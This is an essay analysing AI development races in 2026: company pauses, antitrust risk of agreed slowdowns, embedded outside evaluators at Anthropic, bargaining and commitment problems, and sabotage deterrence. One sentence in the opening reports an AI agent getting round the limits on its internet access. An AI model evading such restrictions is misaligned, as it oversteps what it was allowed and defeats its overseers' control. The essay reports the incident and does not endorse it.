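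Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly in response to their own accidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) and work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

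Whatever its rivals do, a company has reason to stop a system it cannot control. OpenAI's August pause of its reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Such pauses show that a frontier company can withstand a short interruption, but they are poor evidence that it would keep a promise to hold back when its own systems seemed to be working well.

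The closest the companies came to a joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* described it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The voluntary accord covered the companies' internal controls and auditing, not the pace of AI development.

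| Measure in 2026 | Joint? | Slows development? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses after incidents | No | Yes, temporarily |
| White House Accord | Yes, six companies | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period and training delay | No | Yes, somewhat |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | It would bind all frontier companies | Yes, if Congress passed it |

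None of the measures that took effect both slowed development and bound more than one company.

### The legal price of agreeing

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding separately to slow down for safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

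Legal risk makes restraint less valuable and therefore harder to sustain. Let F be the expected legal cost to each company in every period that an agreement continues. The basic condition becomes

**δ ≥ (D − C + F) / (D − N)**

In the example of two identical firms, the threshold was 0.5. It would rise to 0.6 if legal costs equaled a fifth of what each firm earned from collusion, and to 0.7 if they equaled two-fifths. Only future costs count, because a company can't escape liability for past collusion by defecting. Legal risk probably matters most before an agreement exists, when a cautious company can avoid it by refusing to join. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation on safety even when that cooperation is demonstrably beneficial.

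The legal risk depends on how a court classifies the agreement. American courts condemn a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output without considering whether it did any good. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight think safety arguments are unlikely to save an agreement in the first category. They add that a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different from a promise to slow down together. The research promise is legally safer, but it omits the shared commitment to slow down, which is what would restrain a race.

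The law thus pushes companies from explicit towards tacit restraint, in which one company acts alone and hopes that others follow. Even tacit restraint would become risky if the court decided that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement, a question it had not reached in the rulings reported by mid-November. In October, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI was trying to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration. The judge refused to separate it from the others, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

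HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reported a later lawsuit, in which four nonprofit organisations asked a state court in San Francisco, after November's midterm elections, to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. If the nonprofits won, the court would impose the kind of restraint that, according to the users' lawsuit, the companies may not arrange among themselves, and none of the five would have to rely on the others' promises.

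### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic carried out Amodei's first step on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

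Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic does not normally show METR the architecture of its models, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Arms inspections face the same difficulty. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls the original commitment excellent but concludes that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

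Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. But evaluators can police a pacing agreement without understanding everything a company does. They have to notice and report a large training run or the use of a model that should be in quarantine.

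An earlier METR study gives some idea of how long outsiders take to measure how fast a company is improving its AI. From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI's own contribution was much of the reason, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The study took nearly twelve weeks from start to publication, about as long as the nearest rival takes to match a leading model. Permanently embedded staff should be quicker because they would not have to start over each time.

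The report also shows how disclosure can work against restraint. Anthropic redacted much of the explanation for its speed-up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. An evaluator could avoid some of this problem by publishing only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit. Rivals would then have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR, itself. Rivals would also need evaluators of equal standing in every company that signed.

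### Anthropic slows down alone

By late November, Amodei (2026) was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for it and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also barred any new model that advanced the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

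A waiting period slows development more as the research loop gets faster. Suppose each new model does the research for the next. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15 per cent longer, and the legal wait of 60 to 90 days makes it between two-thirds longer and twice as long. If a generation took only a week, the 14-day wait would triple it, and the legal wait would make it 10 to 14 times as long. The rule is therefore a small burden now, but it would greatly slow an intelligence explosion, which is also when a developer would be most tempted to break it.

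The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what the incentive constraint predicts. A company that waits alone gives its rivals that much time in every generation, but not if they all wait too. Anthropic may have had other reasons for starting with a short period, such as wanting to see how waiting affects its research.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch's figures, six weeks is at least half the time the nearest rival has recently taken to match a leading model. The delay has much less effect on Anthropic's overall speed. If the company were improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, and all progress stopped for six weeks, its average speed for the year would still be nearly 1.8 times the earlier rate. In fact, its researchers kept working during the delay. Amodei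 said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

This delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the September statements, because Anthropic could lose customers and its leading position. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public in November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

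In this episode, no company has had to give up a real chance of dominance. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people, so Anthropic was not giving up a chance to have it do so. A developer that thought it or a rival was six weeks from a decisive strategic advantage would have a much harder choice, and we cannot infer what it would do from the companies' behaviour in 2026.

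According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. This resembles the way BP tested its rivals in the Perth petrol market. Amodei thinks good practices spread partly through hiring, because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. That may work for practices that rivals can adopt easily. But a rival that declines to slow down gains weeks on a company that does slow down, though it may lose some recruits. Google, for example, was still releasing models in November, and in September its employee Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company.

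### Protection for incumbents?

Some critics think the companies want to slow down for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents keep new competitors out.

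Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small competitor could carry on as before. But he also wants regulators to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and a challenger would face those rules just as it caught up. If the critics are right, restraint would be more stable, because companies with no newcomers to fear have more to lose if it breaks down. The public might get slower and safer development, but from a few companies that nobody could challenge.

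Other critics want much more than pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he objects only because others might defect, a problem that verification could in principle solve. But Amodei also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which suggests he might say no.

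Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger everybody. With a law, American companies would not have to trust one another. Punto Informatico thinks such a law has become more likely since the Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could veto it. The law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would try to hold them back with export controls on chips and limits on their remote use of data centres.

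## What could settle the rivalry if restraint is fragile, and where would citizens stand?

Rivals who doubt that mutual restraint will last could try to agree now on how to divide whatever AI eventually brings. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states have a similar reason to prefer a peaceful deal to fighting. War destroys lives and property, so the two sides end up with less between them than they started with. Some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off, and Fearon asked why states so often fail to agree on one.

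The same reasoning applies to a race for AI. Suppose a leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, and each side would lose 10 to accidents and wasted effort by racing. Racing is then worth 50 to the leader and 30 to the laggard, so both would prefer any division that gives the leader between 50 and 70 to racing. The width of that range, 20, equals their combined losses from racing, so a more wasteful race leaves more room for a deal.

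Deals can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. In 1904 Russia refused to make concessions to Japan because it thought it was much stronger. Japanese leaders had a more accurate picture of both armies, but they could not prove they were right without revealing how they planned to fight. A developer with a powerful unreleased model would have a similar problem. Rivals might not believe its claims about the model, and a convincing demonstration could show them what to copy.

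Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if a winner-take-all prize cannot be divided, rivals could avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a fight. But the loser of the draw might then fight anyway, so Powell concludes that the real obstacle is the lack of anyone to enforce the deal.

### A promise the winner need not keep

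Suppose A and B would be equally likely to win a fight today, and fighting would destroy a fifth of a prize of 100. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would rather split the prize equally. But A expects a breakthrough that will raise its chance of winning a fight to 90 per cent. A promises that B will still get half.

Once A has the breakthrough, it can expect 72 from a fight and has no reason to accept less. That leaves B with 28 at most. If A bargains hard, B may get little more than the 8 it could expect from a nearly hopeless fight. B can foresee this, so it does better to attack now, when it can expect 40. Paying B in advance doesn't solve the problem, because B can take the money and attack just before the breakthrough.

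Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let d be the share of the prize that fighting destroys, and Δ the coming rise in one side's chance of winning. If both sides are patient, no bargain can stop the declining side from fighting when

**Δ(1 − d) > d**

| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning above which no bargain holds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
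| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| One-third | 50 points |
| Half or more | No rise is large enough |

If one of two equal rivals gained a decisive strategic advantage, its chance of winning a conflict would rise from 50 per cent to nearly 100. On these figures, a bargain between them could survive the shift only if fighting would destroy at least about a third of what was at stake. Fear of a ruinous conflict therefore helps rivals to settle as well as to hold back.

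The shift must also be rapid. If A's chance of winning rose steadily to 90 per cent over three and a half years or more, and both sides discounted the future at about 5 per cent a year, A could in principle get B to settle by letting B have everything in the meantime. A sudden breakthrough leaves no time for that. This is another reason gradual progress in AI would make the rivalry easier to settle.

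In this example, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if A would never attack it. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

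Uncertainty about who will win makes it easier for rivals to agree in advance to share the prize. Two equal rivals can each expect 50 on average from a costless race for 100. If they value resources in proportion to their square root, as in the earlier example, that gamble is worth only as much to each as a certain 25, so both would prefer an agreement to split the prize afterwards, which would give each a certain 50. They could also settle the terms more easily before a leader emerged, since neither would know whether it would be giving up resources or receiving them. Such an agreement would work like fire insurance, except that a court will make an insurer pay, whereas the winner of a contest for dominance would have to share voluntarily, when it no longer faced any uncertainty.

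### Ways to make a promise bind

Companies could share the prize most securely by merging before anyone won it. Their owners would then hold shares in one business, with no separate rival to cheat. Competition authorities might well block the merger, and the merged company would be the single controller that many people fear from a race. Merging might not end the struggle for control either, as the quarrel among OpenAI's founders showed. Powell finds that factions within a country face the same commitment problem as rival states.

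Rivals could instead buy large stakes in each other. Suppose restraint is worth 50 to each of two companies, and a race would leave its winner with 90 and its loser with nothing. A company that defects has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so defecting is worth 63. If each company's original owners held a share s of the other company and kept the rest of their own, defecting would be worth

90 × (0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s)

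This falls below 50 once s exceeds about 36 per cent. Shareholdings that large would also weaken ordinary competition, because a company that owns a third of its rival gains less by taking its customers. And a shareholder depends on courts to enforce its claim, so a winner powerful enough to ignore them could keep the whole 90.

Pledges to share profits have the same weakness, and a company may abandon them well before it wins anything. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

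OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more unusual promise, to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A laggard gives up less by keeping such a promise than a winner does by keeping a promise to share. A company with a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 gives up an expected value of only 10 by dropping out, and the leader might pay more than that for its staff and chips. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safe enough and close enough. In September 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic. It could say that the condition had not been met, and no outsider had the authority to overrule it.

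Fearon suggests that a rising power could give away or limit some of its new strength, a remedy that relies less on promises. In the past, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. In the example above, B would no longer need to attack if A shared enough of its breakthrough to keep A's chance of winning at 75 per cent or below. An AI leader could hand over a model or a supply of chips. Taking these back would be harder than stopping a payment, but handing them over would also put a dangerous technology in more hands.

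In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards making military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments would pay a premium for compliant systems and could shut other suppliers out of lucrative markets. Members would receive these benefits while the cartel operated, so they would not have to rely on a future winner's generosity. The cartel could still break down if one member became strong enough to do without the others' markets.

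Oscar Delaney of IAPS considers building the promise into the AI. The United States could write into its models' rules that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to create a model without this safeguard. Such a rule might still constrain the United States after victory, when international pressure no longer worked. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself this much. China would also need a way to confirm that the models followed the rule.

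### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If rivals cannot trust whoever wins, each might threaten to stop the others from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred a first strike in the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. To keep this stand-off stable, the paper recommends clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and building data centres away from cities.

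Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He puts it at about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would resort to sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent as well. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. These figures are personal judgements, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39 per cent.

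China might hold back because it feared a wider war or expected to catch up anyway. It would also have trouble deciding when to act, since computing power and training runs grow in small steps. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure it would go unpunished.

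*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country has adequate means, short of nuclear weapons, of carrying it out. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. An essay for Australia's Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails because the prize is so large that each side would rush to deploy first, as in the most pessimistic race models.

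*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June, begins with a model in which the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In an invented example with the same structure, each side gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 6 and its victim 1. Each side therefore gains by sabotaging, whatever its rival does.

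MAIM cannot work with payoffs like these. A threat deters a rival only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe. Here a state would sabotage even a rival that held back, because sabotage gives the state a payoff of 6 instead of 5, so the rival gains nothing by holding back.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition is what makes ordinary collusion possible. However, shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose that sabotage by either side made a disaster more likely and so lowered each side's payoff by a further 2. A lone saboteur would then get 4, and each side could believe that the other would not sabotage it if it cooperated.

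These threats and promises would matter less if a breakthrough shifted power less than people fear. Fearon argues in a Perry World House and RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a minuscule economy and 7 per cent of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If a nuclear-armed laggard kept that protection, a breakthrough would raise A's chance of conquering it by much less than 40 points, and a bargain could hold. Leaders would have to believe this, though, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that their expectations about AGI matter more to stability than how close it is.

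In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on withstanding whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop, instead of trying to win or slow the AI race. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

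The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. The United States did not share its advantage or use it to conquer the Soviet Union.

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum that provided for full nuclear collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat. Less than two years later Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from nearly all American nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The agreement failed to bind the stronger country even though the two were close allies.

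In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were in place, so the Soviets would have had to accept inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing. By the end of the year the negotiations had effectively failed.

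This looks like a commitment problem, but perhaps neither government wanted a deal that the other could accept. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Baruch insisted on removing the veto although the Soviets were almost certain to object. Stalin's programme fits both explanations, because a leader who distrusted American promises would also have wanted a bomb.

Historians also differ over why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. It had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. But a shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States still did not attack in 1950, when it had some 300 and the Soviets had a handful. Moral aversion and a public tired of war probably played a part. Complacency may have too, since the CIA thought in 1948 that the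 first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

The case shows that a leader may decline to use a large advantage. But American leaders never had a way to disarm the Soviet Union at little risk to themselves or their allies, so the case isn't evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

### What citizens could expect

Citizens whose work AI takes over will lose bargaining power, as B does, and nobody may be able to enforce the promises that governments and companies make to them today. Powell draws on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson into a similar problem. When the threat of revolution makes the poor temporarily powerful, an elite can offer to share its wealth, but the poor have reason to expect the sharing to stop once the threat has passed. If the elite extends the vote to them instead, they gain power that lasts longer.

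By the same reasoning, citizens should prefer voting shares in AI companies, or public control of some of the chips, to a promise of a generous income later. They would need to get these while workers could still strike and voters could still remove a government. Even then, their rights would depend on police and soldiers obeying the law. Fearon's essay cites a warning by Tom Davidson and colleagues that a leader might use AI systems loyal only to him to carry out a coup.

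If those who control AI reached a lasting accommodation, they would be less likely to go to war or rush AI development. They could also easily afford to be generous. If world output rose a hundredfold, giving everyone today's average income would take 1 per cent of it. But they would have little need to win public support, and they could agree not to take in each other's emigrants or critics.

An open race helps citizens only if the rivals need something from them, such as votes, business or loyalty. Low prices are little use to people who have lost their wages and have no other income. A race for dominance can also put a generous power at a disadvantage. Suppose two powers of equal size reinvest everything they do not give to the public. If one gives nothing and grows by 30 per cent a year, the other, which gives away a tenth of its output, grows by 27 per cent. After ten years the second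 is about a fifth smaller than the first, and after thirty it is half the size.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* similarly argues that each company does better by using higher productivity to expand than by shortening the working week. Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he expected. But their pay also rose enormously, so competition benefited them while employers still needed their labour.

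A single winner would not need to outgrow a rival, so it could give the public as much as it liked. But everyone would depend on one ruler or ruling group, with nowhere else to go. Suppose any ruler has an even chance of treating people well. The chance that everybody is treated badly is then 50 per cent with a single winner and 25 per cent with two powers that decide independently. With two powers, people might also be able to move from the worse to the better. A single winner may have a less than even chance of treating people well, because a race favours those most willing to take risks and break agreements.

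### If the collusion breaks down

When a price cartel collapses, customers usually benefit, because the firms have to keep competing. In a winner-take-all contest, customers benefit only until somebody wins. Vanderbilt's steamboat line, for example, had no reason to keep carrying passengers for free once its rival collapsed.

Whether citizens should want the collusion to break down depends on how long competition would last. Let a be what they receive each year under accommodation, c what they receive under open competition and s what a single winner would give them. If r is the rate at which they discount the future and h the yearly chance that somebody wins for good, a breakdown leaves them better off when

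**h(a − s) < r(c − a)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that citizens receive 3 a year under competition, 2 under collusion and 1 under a permanent single winner. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, they gain from a breakdown of collusion only if the chance of a permanent winner emerging is below 3 per cent a year. If the winner would give them nothing, the chance must be below 1.5 per cent. A winner more generous than the colluding powers would reverse the conclusion. If followers catch up so reliably that nobody can win, the chance is close to zero and the ordinary case against cartels applies.

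Citizens might do better still if the rivals gave up only the contest for dominance and kept competing for customers, residents and public approval. A government could try to arrange this among its own companies by allowing them to agree on the pace of development while still prosecuting price-fixing. But maintaining that agreement would require the companies to meet regularly and watch one another closely, which would also make it easier for them to fix prices.
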